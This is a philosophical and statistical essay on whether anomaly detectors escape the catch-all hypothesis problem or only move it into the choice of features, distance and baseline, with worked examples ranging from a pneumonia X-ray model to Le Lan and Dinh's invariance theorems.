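# Whether anomaly detection only moves the catch-all hypothesis into the choice of features and baseline

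## The catch-all hypothesis, anomaly detectors, and the argument that links them

An anomaly detector is a statistical rule that flags a case when it differs enough from a set of reference cases taken as normal. Banks use anomaly detectors to look for fraudulent payments, and AI developers use them to look for inputs on which a model may be doing something unusual. Whoever builds a detector has to describe the normal cases but does not seem to need to describe the abnormal ones, which is a large part of the appeal.

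Anomaly detection appeals most to people with an older problem. Someone who judges a theory by ruling out its rivals can rule out only the rivals that somebody has thought of. The rest fall under what philosophers and statisticians call the catch-all hypothesis, the claim that none of the hypotheses under consideration is true. This claim doesn't specify what is true instead, so it makes no definite predictions, and it is hard to see what evidence would count against it. An engineer who checks an AI system against a list of known faults has the same problem, because the system may have a fault that isn't on the list.

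An anomaly detector needs no list of faults, so it seems to avoid this problem. Critics reply that someone must still decide what to measure, how to turn the measurements into a distance, and which cases count as normal. They hold that these decisions involve assumptions, usually unstated, about what can go wrong. If the critics are right, the catch-all hypothesis has moved from the list of explanations into the design of the detector. The move could still be an improvement. To judge whether it is, it helps to know why the catch-all causes trouble in a list of explanations.

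### Bayes' theorem with "something else" on the list

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence. It takes two numbers for each hypothesis. The prior is how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence came in, and the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Multiply the two for every hypothesis on the list and add up the products. The posterior probability of any one hypothesis is its own product divided by that total:

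P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁) P(E | H₁) / [P(H₁) P(E | H₁) + P(H₂) P(E | H₂) + … + P(Hₖ) P(E | Hₖ)]

Salmon's 1990 essay on how scientists choose between theories, *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, illustrates the rule with a factory that makes can openers. A new machine makes 5,000 a day, 1% of them defective, and an old machine makes 1,000 a day, 3% of them defective. That is 50 defective can openers a day from the new machine and 30 from the old one. If a can opener picked at random is defective, the probability that it came from the new machine is therefore 50/80, or 5/8.

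The sum works because the factory is known to have only two machines. There is no such guarantee that a list of scientific theories is complete. Nineteenth-century physicists had a wave theory and a particle theory of light, and they could not be sure that either was true. Following the philosopher Abner Shimony, Salmon therefore adds a third hypothesis, that both theories are false, and uses Shimony's name for it, the "catchall". The list now covers every possibility by construction, but the sum in the denominator has a new term. Calculating that term requires the catchall's likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if both theories are false.

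In *The “catch-all” factor*, an exchange with Leonard Savage and others published in 1962, the statistician George Barnard argued that nobody can say how probable the data are under a catch-all hypothesis. He began by noting that probabilities add up to one only over a complete list, and that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Savage, a leading advocate of treating probability as a personal degree of belief, answered that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". Barnard asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else". A hypothesis is only of use here if it lets someone compute the probability of the data, and "something else" does not. Savage had already partly conceded the point, calling the probability of a datum given "something else" particularly vague and "an unpleasant reality", but he thought it did little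 harm as long as "something else" was itself very improbable.

A small example shows how much harm it does. Suppose an engineer has a model meant to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays, and she considers two accounts of what it learned. It may have learned the signs of the disease, or it may have learned to recognise the scanner of one hospital whose patients are sicker than average, which would let it guess well without recognising the disease. She gives these accounts priors of 0.6 and 0.3 and leaves 0.1 for the catch-all. The model then passes a set of tests, which it would do with probability 0.9 if it had learned the disease and 0.3 if it had learned the scanner. For the catch-all, she can only write an unknown probability, q.

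| What the model learned | Prior | Probability of passing | Posterior if q = 0 | Posterior if q = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs of pneumonia | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| The hospital's scanner | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Something else | 0.1 | q | 0 | 0.14 |

The posterior of the favoured account is 0.54 / (0.63 + 0.1q), so it lies between 0.74 and 0.86, and the test results do not narrow the range. An engineer might accept that range, but it is this narrow only because she set the prior of the catch-all at 0.1. If she raised it to 0.4 and scaled the other two priors down to 0.4 and 0.2, the posterior of the favoured account would lie between 0.44 and 0.86.

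Writers on the subject disagree about how probable the catch-all is. Savage thought the probability of "something else" was usually "definitely very small". Shimony, as Salmon reports him, argued from the history of science that the catch-all deserves a fairly high prior and the theories already proposed fairly low ones, because science is difficult and the successful theory has often been one that nobody had yet conceived. Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian in the 1962 discussion, called his own prior for unlisted hypotheses ε, the usual mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to one, and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance".

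Salmon explains why more thought about q does not help. The catch-all is logically equivalent to a long disjunction of all the unlisted theories, including those nobody has yet imagined. Some of these theories entail the evidence, so its likelihood on them is one, while on others it is low or zero. The likelihood on the catch-all is an average over all of them, weighted by how plausible each one is, so nobody can compute it without knowing what the theories are. Salmon concludes that estimating it amounts to "an attempt to guess the future history of science", which nobody can do reliably.

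He has a way out, and it costs something. If the question is only which of two named theories is better, one can divide the posterior of the first by the posterior of the second. Both have the same total underneath, so the total cancels and the catch-all goes with it. In the X-ray example the odds of "signs of pneumonia" against "scanner" are 0.54 to 0.09, or six to one, whatever q may be. Lindley's answer to Barnard was similar in spirit: all probabilities are conditional on something, so let these be conditional on the truth lying among the hypotheses so far suggested. Barnard replied that one does not know that the condition holds, and that figures resting on different lists of alternatives need not be comparable. (The statistician E. S. Pearson suggested that one start by knowing perfectly well that the probabilities are conditional, and forget it on reaching the answer.)

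Comparing named rivals cannot show that all of them are wrong. In 1831 the optician David Brewster reported to the British Association for the Advancement of Science that certain gases remove very narrow lines from the spectrum of sunlight, a phenomenon he had discovered himself. He could not see how the wave theory would explain a gas that stops light of one precise wavelength but lets through light of almost the same wavelength. The particle theory, which he preferred, did no better. Salmon remarks that with hindsight the catch-all was looking very strong at that point, since these lines belong to the phenomena that helped to overthrow classical physics. A ratio of posteriors would still have ranked the wave theory against the particle theory, when a physicist of 1831 could have used a warning that neither fitted.

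The philosopher Chloé de Canson thinks the catch-all is less hopeless than Salmon makes it. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), she argues that one can know useful things about a proposition without being able to spell out its content. Her example is a person who receives a wrapped book and can think of only two kinds it might be, a novel or a collection of poems. If the giver is an enthusiast for experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is something else. The recipient may even find that easier to judge than whether a novel is likelier than poems. De Canson adds that many ordinary hypotheses are also hard to assess, so difficulty alone is no reason to single out the catch-all.

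That is a fair correction to Salmon's phrase "totally intractable". The book case works because the recipient knows something about where the gift came from. An engineer would have equivalent knowledge if she had a record of earlier models that passed similar tests and later turned out to follow a rule nobody had listed. She could use the record to estimate q, at least for the kinds of rule that people eventually discovered, but she would learn less from it about rules that stayed hidden.

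### Unconceived alternatives, in science and in AI assurance

An unconceived alternative is a serious rival explanation that fits the evidence but that nobody has yet thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford based an argument on such alternatives in a 2006 book, and Magnus (2009) sets it out in three steps in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*. First, past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their favourite successful theories. Second, present scientists therefore fail in the same way. Third, we should therefore not believe our best theories in so far as they rest on eliminative inference, which means ruling out every candidate but one and concluding that the remaining one is true. The argument does not apply when all the candidates are known. If one of five people in a secluded manor must have committed a murder and four have alibis, the detective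 can name the fifth. Stanford's target is theories about remote subjects, such as the constitution of matter or the distant past of the Earth, where nobody can be confident that every candidate has been considered.

If Stanford is right, there is a limit to how probable evidence can make the best available theory. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that if at least one unconceived theory is probably as plausible as the best theory on the list, the catch-all should get about the same prior as the best theory. Even if evidence then eliminates every other named rival, the best theory's probability will not rise above about one half, because no evidence counts against a theory that nobody has articulated. The same paper argues, however, that the historical cases show at most that people are bad at noticing good alternatives when they exist, not that any exist in a given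 field today. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, also replies to Stanford, and argues that the likelihood of an undetected rival depends on social and historical facts, such as how scientific communities are organised and how much time a theory has had. By that standard, an account of what a model learned is more likely to have an undetected rival if the model finished training last month, because few people have looked for one, and not for long.

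In AI assurance, which aims to establish that a system is fit to use, the favoured hypothesis is "the model learned the rule we wanted" and the evidence is that it passed its tests. The unconceived alternative is a rule that nobody listed and that gives the same answers on every test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) presents a simple version of this problem, Nelson Goodman's puzzle, using the invented word "blite". An object is blite if it is first examined by some future date and is black, or is first examined after that date and is white. Every black raven seen so far fits "all ravens are black" and "all ravens are blite" equally well. The two rules differ only on ravens that nobody has examined yet.

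Nobody believes that ravens are blite, but a trained model can learn a rule that splits in this way without anyone intending it. If all the test images came from three hospitals, the model may follow the right rule on those images and some other rule on images from a fourth. Training also selects for success on cases much like the tests, so a rule that survived training will tend to pass them whether or not anyone has thought of it, which raises q. Suppose q is 0.9, the same as for the intended rule. Passing the tests then lowers the engineer's confidence in the scanner hypothesis, but raises it in the intended rule from 0.6 to 0.75 and in "something else" from 0.1 to 0.125. Confidence in "something else" rises whenever q is above 0.7.

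Making the list of hypotheses logically complete does not help either. "The model follows the intended rule, or it does not" covers every possibility, but the second half makes no prediction about any particular image. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* gives a parallel example from astronomy. If the sun-centred theory is false, the stars might or might not show a yearly shift in position, depending on how it is false, so the bare denial of the theory cannot be tested as the theory can.

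### What an anomaly detector consists of

Instead of asking which account of the model is true, the engineer can ask whether today's image resembles the images on which the model did well. For that she needs four things. She needs features, the quantities by which a case is described to the detector, also called its representation; for an X-ray these might be brightness and sharpness, or thousands of numbers that another program extracts. She needs a baseline, the reference cases (or a distribution fitted to them) that define normal, such as 10,000 images from the hospitals where the model passed. The score is a number that says how far a new case lies from normal, computed from the features with a distance or a probability model. Last comes a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Write φ(x) for the features of a case x, B for the baseline, s for the score and t for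 the threshold, and the whole detector is one line:

flag x if s(φ(x), B) > t

A detector can make two kinds of error: flagging a normal case and missing an anomaly. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of a given kind of anomaly that it flags. A detector has one false-alarm rate for a given population of normal cases, but a separate detection rate for each kind of anomaly. Lowering the threshold never reduces any of these rates, so a user who wants to catch more anomalies must usually accept more false alarms.

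Barnard's penny works well as an anomaly-detection problem. The baseline is a fair penny, and the only feature is the number of heads in 100 tosses of the penny being tested. The score is the distance of that number from 50, and the detector flags the penny if the score is 10 or more, so it would flag a penny that came up heads 63 times. A fair coin scores 10 or more about one time in twenty, a figure Salmon gives in another context, so the false-alarm rate is roughly 5%.

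Nobody had to say how probable heads is given "something else", because the false-alarm rate depends only on how fair pennies behave. Similarly, the engineer with the X-rays can set aside 1,000 further normal images, put the threshold where ten of them exceed it, and expect a false-alarm rate near 1% as long as future normal images resemble those. She needs no example of an abnormal image and no theory of what might be wrong with one. The detector doesn't need the unknown q because it never computes the denominator of Bayes' theorem, which is where q appears. R. A. Fisher's significance tests, which can count against a hypothesis without a specified alternative, have the same structure. Unlike a ratio of two posteriors, an alarm can also go off when every named explanation is wrong.

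The other error rate, how often the rule misses an unfair penny, depends on how the penny is unfair. If the penny has a bias of 60 to 40 towards heads, the rule flags it a little over half the time. If it has two heads, the rule always flags it. But if some mechanism makes the penny alternate between heads and tails, it is as far from fair as a penny can be, yet it gives exactly 50 heads in every 100 tosses and the rule never flags it. The detection rate for "something else" could therefore be anything from zero to one. This raises Barnard's question in a slightly different form: how probable is a high score given a failure that nobody has described?

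### The argument, premise by premise

The critics' case can be written as five premises and a conclusion.

1. A detector needs chosen features, a score and a baseline.
2. These choices decide which departures from normal the detector catches.
3. No choice catches all departures equally well.
4. So whoever makes the choice relies on a view, stated or not, of what could go wrong.
5. An unconceived failure may be one that this view leaves out.

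Conclusion: the catch-all has moved from the list of hypotheses into the design of the detector.

Premise 1 follows from what a detector is. It leaves out the threshold because the threshold affects how many alarms the user gets but not the order in which cases trigger them, which depends only on the other three parts.

Premise 2 is nearly as secure. A detector uses only a case's features, so two cases with the same features get the same score and verdict, however different they are otherwise. A rule that counts heads gives the same result for a fair penny that happens to give 50 heads and a penny that strictly alternates between heads and tails. Physics has a similar case. After Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800, anyone with a battery and a compass could have found that an electric current turns a magnetic needle, but Hans Christian Oersted found it only in 1820. According to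 Salmon, one obstacle was that a current turns the needle until it lies across the wire. If the needle starts out across the wire and the current runs the right way, the needle does not move, so an experimenter with that arrangement would have recorded nothing unusual.

Premise 3 is stronger than the penny example can support. A user worried about pennies that alternate between heads and tails can detect them by adding a second feature, the number of switches. But each added check produces its own false alarms, so the user must raise the thresholds to hold the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, which makes the rule worse at detecting a simple bias towards heads. The example doesn't settle whether a cleverer detector could do well against everything.

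The argument is most open to objection at the step to premise 4, because "relies on a view" can mean two things. The first is that the designer has beliefs about what could go wrong and chose the features accordingly. Oersted's story gives this reading some support. Physicists already knew that a static charge does not move a compass needle, which gave them a reason not to look, and Salmon attributes part of the delay to metaphysical commitments. But a designer may also pick features because they are easy to record, without thinking about failures at all. The second reading requires no belief from the designer. The detector will catch a failure only if it shows up in the chosen features, so anyone who trusts the detector depends on that. Since the critics add "stated or not", they seem to mean this second, weaker claim, which is much easier to defend but also less damaging.

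For premise 5, the nearest thing in the philosophical literature is Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, which argues that scientists can fail to conceive of observations, methods and instruments as well as theories. Rowbottom imagines a history in which a virus wiped out all rabbits long ago and no living person has heard of them. In 1850, archaeologists studying an ancient civilisation in Iberia find its temples full of pictures of ducks and conclude that the duck was sacred. Then somebody digs up the remains of a rabbit, and a young archaeologist realises that the pictures could just as well be of rabbits. Only the description under which everyone had been recording the pictures has changed. A detector whose feature was "number of ducks in the mural" would have rated every temple as normal, and refining its score or threshold would not have helped, because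 the mistake was made when the pictures were identified as ducks, before any were counted.

### Two versions of the conclusion

Even if anomaly detection moves the catch-all hypothesis into the detector's design, the move may be well worth making. The weak relocation claim is that every detector design relies on some assumption about possible failures. The strong relocation claim is that moving this assumption into the design gains nothing.

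The five premises support at most the weak claim. Premise 5 is only that an unconceived failure *may* escape, which doesn't imply that a detector is no better than a list of named faults. A detector can catch a failure that nobody has conceived if the failure leaves a trace, meaning a difference in the features that the detector measures. For example, a smoke alarm goes off for fires whose cause nobody foresaw, because very different fires produce smoke. The people who installed it assumed, roughly, that dangerous things make smoke. That assumption misses carbon monoxide leaks, but it still covers many fires that no one could have listed. A list of explanations can't do this, because a cause missing from the list has no likelihood attached to it.

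The smoke alarm example makes the strong claim look easier to dismiss than it is. People know a good deal about fires, including fires with unknown causes, and that knowledge justifies confidence that the next one will produce smoke. Such knowledge may be missing for a new kind of AI failure. The detection rate for "something else" could then be anywhere from zero to one, just as q could, and the engineer has replaced one number she cannot estimate with another. But to reach the strong claim, critics also need the premise that the assumption built into a detector is no easier to state, check or get right than the likelihood of the catch-all was, and premises 1 to 5 do not establish it.

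Defenders of anomaly detection can resist the argument at several points. Premise 2 is hard to deny, and the disagreement there is over how much a particular choice of features, distance or baseline matters. Anyone who hopes for a single detector that covers every kind of anomaly is denying premise 3. Statisticians who test a hypothesis without specifying an alternative can reply to premise 4 that choosing what to measure does not amount to holding a hypothesis about what is wrong. Researchers who work on mechanistic anomaly detection try to flag cases in which a model produces its output by a different internal process from the one it uses on trusted cases. They would challenge premise 1 by taking the features and the baseline from the model's own workings, which leaves a human designer less to choose. They also hope to weaken premise 5, because a failure that nobody imagined would still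 have to run through the model somehow. The reply that concedes most accepts all five premises and the weak claim, and denies only the extra premise, because one can test the remaining assumption by planting failures in a system and counting how many the detector catches.

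## How the choice of features and distance decides what counts as unusual

The rule that counts heads misses the alternating penny because the count throws away the order of the tosses. But the designer would still influence what counts as unusual even if the description kept everything. Two descriptions can hold exactly the same information about every case, so that each can be converted into the other and back, and still lead to opposite conclusions about which cases are unusual. So premise 2, that the designer's choices decide which departures the detector catches, does not depend on the description leaving something out.

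### Many regions hold 95% of the normal cases

A designer who accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% needs a region of the feature space that contains 95% of normal cases, and the detector will flag whatever falls outside it. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many regions qualify. Take a single feature that follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The designer could flag values more than 1.96 away from zero, only values above 1.645, or only values within 0.063 of zero. Each rule has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so that rate is not enough to choose between them. The third rule is the only one that would catch a sensor jammed at zero, even though it looks absurd to flag values at the peak of the distribution.

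The most common way to pick a region is density scoring, which fits a probability model to the normal cases and flags the cases where the density, or probability per unit of volume, is lowest. Later writers usually trace it to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which proposed a measure of novelty for neural networks whose inputs might differ from their training data. On the bell curve, density scoring picks out the two tails, which most people would also pick by eye.

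Flagging low-density cases as anomalies works less well on photographs. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained density models on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and found that the models gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to new pictures of animals and vehicles. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that this result was predictable. If normal cases follow a bell curve around zero and anomalies follow a much narrower one around zero, the anomalies all fall near the peak of the normal curve, so their average density is higher than that of the normal cases. The effect becomes extreme with many features. Given 1,000 independent bell-curve features, the density is highest where all of them are zero, yet nearly every case lies about 32 standard deviations from that point. Nobody would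 ever see a case at the centre, although its density would be some 10²¹⁷ times that of an ordinary case.

The typicality test is a response to this. It flags a case if the logarithm of its density is far above or far below the average for normal cases, so it would flag the case at the centre. But Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the choice of the typical set as the normal region is arbitrary too. Their example is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 tosses, the typical sequences have close to 75 heads. A run of 100 heads is not typical, although it is the most probable sequence, about 850 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the run of 100 heads gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total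 probability. If the reason for trusting the typical set is that it is small and contains nearly all the probability, the altered set is slightly better.

### The same cases under a different description

Density scoring and the typicality test share a more basic weakness, which is that a density depends on the scale of measurement. If f is an invertible function that turns an old description x into a new one, the density changes as follows:

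p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Here f′(x) is the slope of f at x. The density falls where f stretches the scale, because the same probability is spread over a wider range, and rises where f compresses the scale. With several features, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much f stretches volume around x.

Suppose a feature x lies between 0 and 1 and normal cases have density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so density scoring ranks the case at 0.1 as more unusual. If the recorded feature is x² instead, the density is divided by the slope of x², which is 2x. The new density is 1 everywhere, so the two cases are equally unusual. If the recorded feature is x⁴, the slope is 4x³ and the density is 1/(2x²), which makes the case at x = 0.9 more unusual.

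| Recorded feature | Density of the case x = 0.1 | Density of the case x = 0.9 | More unusual | Flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 | x below 0.224 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | neither | the score cannot choose |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | 0.9 | x above 0.975 |

The cases and the probability of any given set of them are the same throughout. The typicality test does somewhat better here. It flags the cases below 0.224 whether the colleague records x or x⁴, because the case with the average log-density is the same in both descriptions, at about x = 0.61. But under x² every case has the same density, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

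Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) note in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that a linear change of scale, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, stretches the scale equally everywhere and so preserves the ranking. Non-linear changes are common, and they can alter it. Suppose a bank's payments have a median of £100 and their natural logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the bank records logarithms, a £5 payment has about a sixth of the density of a £1,000 payment, so the small payment looks stranger. If the bank records pounds, the £1,000 payment has about one thirty-second of the density of the £5 payment, so the large one looks stranger. Thieves sometimes test a stolen card with a tiny purchase and sometimes go straight for a large one. Whoever chose between pounds and logarithms therefore made one kind of fraud look more unusual than the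 other, very likely without thinking about fraud.

Trained detectors show the same dependence. Kasieczka and colleagues, who work on searches for new particles of unknown type at the Large Hadron Collider, generated artificial data with two features. In each feature, normal cases followed a bell curve around 0 and anomalies followed one around 1. The researchers trained two networks on the data. One was an autoencoder, which compresses each case and reconstructs it, and treats poor reconstruction as a sign of an anomaly. The other was a normalizing flow, which estimates density directly. Both worked reasonably well. When the researchers replaced each feature with its percentile among normal cases, both failed to find the anomalies. When they instead applied the function tanh(x + 2), which squeezes high values together, both did worse than chance and systematically discarded anomalies. Kasieczka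 and colleagues acknowledge that they contrived these transformations to do damage. On realistic simulated collisions, the effect was smaller but not negligible.

### Le Lan and Dinh's two theorems

Le Lan and Dinh ask whether a perfect density model would help. They start from the idea that a photograph is only a record of an object, and that the record's format should not affect whether the object is an anomaly. They therefore propose that a detector with unlimited data and computing capacity should give the same results under any continuous, invertible change of description. Density scoring and the typicality test do not meet this standard, but a perfect classifier of cats does, because anyone who converts the pictures to a new format can convert the rule too.

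Their Proposition 1 is about how far the verdicts can move. Choose any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, however perverse. Provided that the density of normal cases is positive throughout a convex region (one without dents or holes), there is an invertible change of description under which the density of every case equals its score. For a single feature the recipe is

f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt

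The slope of this function is p(x)/s(x), so dividing p(x) by the slope leaves s(x). If p(x) = 2x and s(x) = 1, the function is x², the description under which all cases looked alike. With several features, changing one of them is enough. So somebody could pick any 5% of normal cases, choose a description that gives them a density of about 0.1 and everything else a density of 1, and have both methods flag exactly those cases.

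Requiring the features to follow a standard joint distribution, such as the bell curve that several representation-learning methods aim for, does not prevent this if there are at least two features. Proposition 2 states that for any normal case and any anomaly inside the region, an invertible change of description swaps the two and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The proof first transforms the distribution so that the cases spread evenly over a square or cube. It then draws a disc around the two chosen points, centred halfway between them (stretching the space first if the disc would not fit), and rotates each point in the disc by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The two chosen points make half a turn and so change places, while points at the rim do not move. The rotation does not crowd or thin out the points, so they stay evenly spread. Undoing the initial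 transformation then restores the original distribution, with the two cases exchanged.

By Proposition 2, a detector that uses only the distribution of normal cases and satisfies the principle must flag either every case inside the region or none, since a permitted change of description can turn any one of them into any other without altering the distribution. To tell these cases apart and still satisfy the principle, a detector needs further information, which Le Lan and Dinh want designers to supply and state. A critic could just as well conclude that the principle is too demanding. The cat classifier can satisfy it because labelled examples determine what a change of format must preserve, but an anomaly detector has no such labels. Either way, the distribution of normal cases doesn't determine which of them are odd.

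### When density and distance disagree

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example that needs no strange transformation. They generate a picture of 125 by 125 pixels, each with three colour values. Nearly all the pixels are black, with each value spread evenly between 0 and 10. A few are white, with values between 255 and 256, and about one in 10,000 is dark grey, with values between 10 and 11. Anyone looking at the picture would pick out the white pixels, but density scoring and the typicality test flag only the grey ones, which look almost black.

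This happens because the black pixels fill a cube of side 10, with a volume of 1,000, while the white pixels fill a cube of volume 1. If one pixel in 1,001 is white, black and white both have a density of about 0.001, and grey has a tenth of that. The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, or about one in a billion, but that must be a mistake. At that share, the picture would almost certainly contain no white pixels, and any that appeared would have by far the lowest density. A share of 1/1001 produces the densities in the paper and about 16 white pixels in the picture.

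Density scoring is defensible here because grey pixels really are ten times rarer than white ones. White stands out to the eye because it is far from black, which is different from being rare. A detector based on distance would also rank white as more unusual than grey. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, measures how many standard deviations a case lies from the average normal case, adjusting for features that vary together. By that measure, a white pixel lies about 31 standard deviations from the average and a grey one about 0.65, which is closer than many of the black pixels. The two scores therefore pick out different colours, even with the same pixels, features and baseline.

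Distance also depends on how the cases are described. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, note that Mahalanobis distances stay the same under any invertible linear change of features but not, in general, under a non-linear one. They also describe a risk in the routine step of subtracting each case's own mean and dividing by its own spread. After this step, a customer who makes payments of £10, £20 and £30 looks identical to one who makes payments of £1,000, £2,000 and £3,000. This is useful if only the pattern of payments matters, but it hides any anomaly in their overall size. To cover both possibilities, Yi and colleagues treat half their features this way and scale the other half against the normal cases as a group, which preserves magnitude.

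### The catch-all's likelihood returns as a background density

Density scoring more or less assumes that the density of anomalies is the same everywhere. Let p(x) be the density of normal cases and q(x) the density of anomalies. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of hypothesis testing, shows that the rule with the highest detection rate for a given false-alarm rate flags a case when q(x)/p(x) is above some threshold. If q(x) is constant, this ratio is large exactly where p(x) is small, so the best rule is density scoring.

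Scott and Blanchard (2009) state in *Novelty detection* that the standard method is equivalent to assuming that novelties are uniformly distributed, and that it can do arbitrarily badly if they are far from uniform and overlap with the normal cases. Zhang and Wischik attribute the underlying observation to Bishop, and *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) repeats it for detectors that score inputs by their likelihood. Le Lan and Dinh call the density that stands for the anomalies a background distribution.

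Barnard objected to the catch-all hypothesis because nobody can say how probable the data are given "something else". Density scoring implicitly assumes that, given something else, every value of the chosen features is equally probable. What counts as equally probable depends on the scale, so each choice of features implies a different guess about how anomalies are distributed. If the feature is x, the guess is that anomalies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it is x⁴, the guess is that x⁴ is spread evenly, which gives anomalies a density of 4x³ in x and concentrates them towards 1. If it is x², the implied density of anomalies is 2x, the same as that of normal cases, so no method could tell the two apart.

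The guess matters a good deal if one turns the score into a probability. With a prior of 0.1 for "something else", as in the engineer's X-ray model, and an observation of x = 0.1, the posterior probability of an anomaly is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%, if anomalies are spread evenly over x, but about 0.2% if they are spread evenly over x⁴.

Scott and Blanchard's word "equivalent" is slightly too strong. Density scoring is also the best rule against any background that becomes more common relative to normal cases as the normal density falls. If normal cases follow a bell curve, a wider bell curve with the same centre is such a background. People can use density scoring without believing in a uniform background, or in any background. But the critics seem right that it works well only against anomalies that are relatively more common where normal cases are sparse, and that "sparse"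 has a meaning only in the chosen features.

One can also make the guess openly, by choosing q(x) and scoring cases by the ratio of p(x) to q(x). Le Lan and Dinh recommend this, partly because their theorems don't apply to the ratio: a change of description divides p(x) and q(x) by the same slope, which cancels. Zhang and Wischik show that several detectors amount to such ratios and differ mainly in q(x), the background. Some researchers train a second model on a large, varied collection of internet pictures, and so guess that anomalies will look like pictures in general. Others train the second model on corrupted versions of the normal pictures. A third group uses a general-purpose compression program, and in effect flags a picture if the program can encode it in fewer bits than the model of normal pictures can. That background favours simple pictures, so it helps detect the house numbers,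 which are smoother and easier to compress than animals and vehicles. It would not obviously help with an anomaly more intricate than the normal pictures.

There is one way to avoid guessing altogether. Scott and Blanchard suppose that the designer has a sample of normal cases and also an unlabelled sample in which a share π of the cases are anomalies. Nobody needs to know which ones, or even how large π is. The density of the unlabelled sample divided by the density of normal cases is

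(1 − π) + π q(x)/p(x)

which rises and falls with q(x)/p(x). Ranking cases by this quantity therefore ranks them in the best possible order, and a designer can estimate the ranking by training an ordinary classifier to tell the two samples apart. Suppose 5% of recent X-rays have some fault that nobody has identified, and the fault makes a certain kind of image 20 times as common as it is among normal X-rays. That kind of image will then be 1.95 times as common in the recent sample as in the reference sample, and the classifier can pick up the difference. Kasieczka and colleagues included a detector of this type in their experiment, trained on a mixture with 10% anomalies, and it performed equally well under all three descriptions.

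This is the best reply to Barnard so far, because the data supply the likelihood he said nobody could state. But it works only for a failure that has already happened often enough to alter the proportions in a sample, and it needs a reference sample with less of that failure or none. If the unlabelled sample contains no anomalies, the classifier has to separate two identical distributions, and Scott and Blanchard warn that the resulting rule could be arbitrarily poor. Their remedy is to add a few artificial, uniformly distributed points to the unlabelled sample. If real anomalies are present, they outweigh the artificial points. If none are, the method falls back on density scoring and its assumption that anomalies are uniformly distributed.

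### Whether some descriptions are natural

One reply to Le Lan and Dinh is that people don't record features like x⁴. Le Lan and Dinh chose the transformations in their proofs to cause problems for detectors, and they say that people rarely design input features to mislead a detector. Perhaps brightness and sharpness describe an X-ray better than a scrambled function of the two, and a detector only needs to be right when it is given a good description.

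Goodman's puzzle about "blite" ravens, better known in its "grue" version, is the standard obstacle to saying what makes a description good. "Grue" means green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Most people want to dismiss the word because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman showed that which definitions mention a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Descriptions of data have the same symmetry. x⁴ is a function of x, but x is also a function of x⁴, and nothing in the mathematics makes either one the original.

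Goodman held that some descriptions deserve more trust than others. He thought "green" deserves trust because people have used it, and words connected with it, in many predictions that came true. He called this entrenchment. Defenders of anomaly detection can reasonably answer that a designer who uses features that have served a field well for decades is relying on their record, which the transformations in Le Lan and Dinh's proofs lack. Le Lan and Dinh's principle, which treats all invertible descriptions alike, looks too strong by comparison.

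Entrenchment makes the assumption behind the features reasonable in many cases, but it is still an assumption, and how much entrenchment helps depends on the field. Pounds and the logarithms of pounds are both well entrenched, yet they led to different conclusions about the £5 payment. Some features also look natural only because nobody remembers who made them. Le Lan and Dinh mention that manufacturers tuned the colour response of film and sensors to the "Shirley card", a reference photograph which for decades showed a white woman, so the pixel values that a detector receives already reflect a decision about which faces should come out well. Finally, a feature's record of success comes from regularities and faults that people have already met, so it is weaker evidence that the feature will reveal a new kind of failure.

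There is also experimental evidence that features matter less than the theorems suggest. Yi and colleagues passed data through an untrained neural network with random weights and used the Mahalanobis distance as the score. They measured performance as the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so 50% is chance. The average over 47 tabular data sets was 86.4%, the highest of the methods they compared. A related version reached 90.4% on images of manufactured products with visible defects. If almost any transformation would work, it is hard to argue that detection depends on a designer's hidden views about failure.

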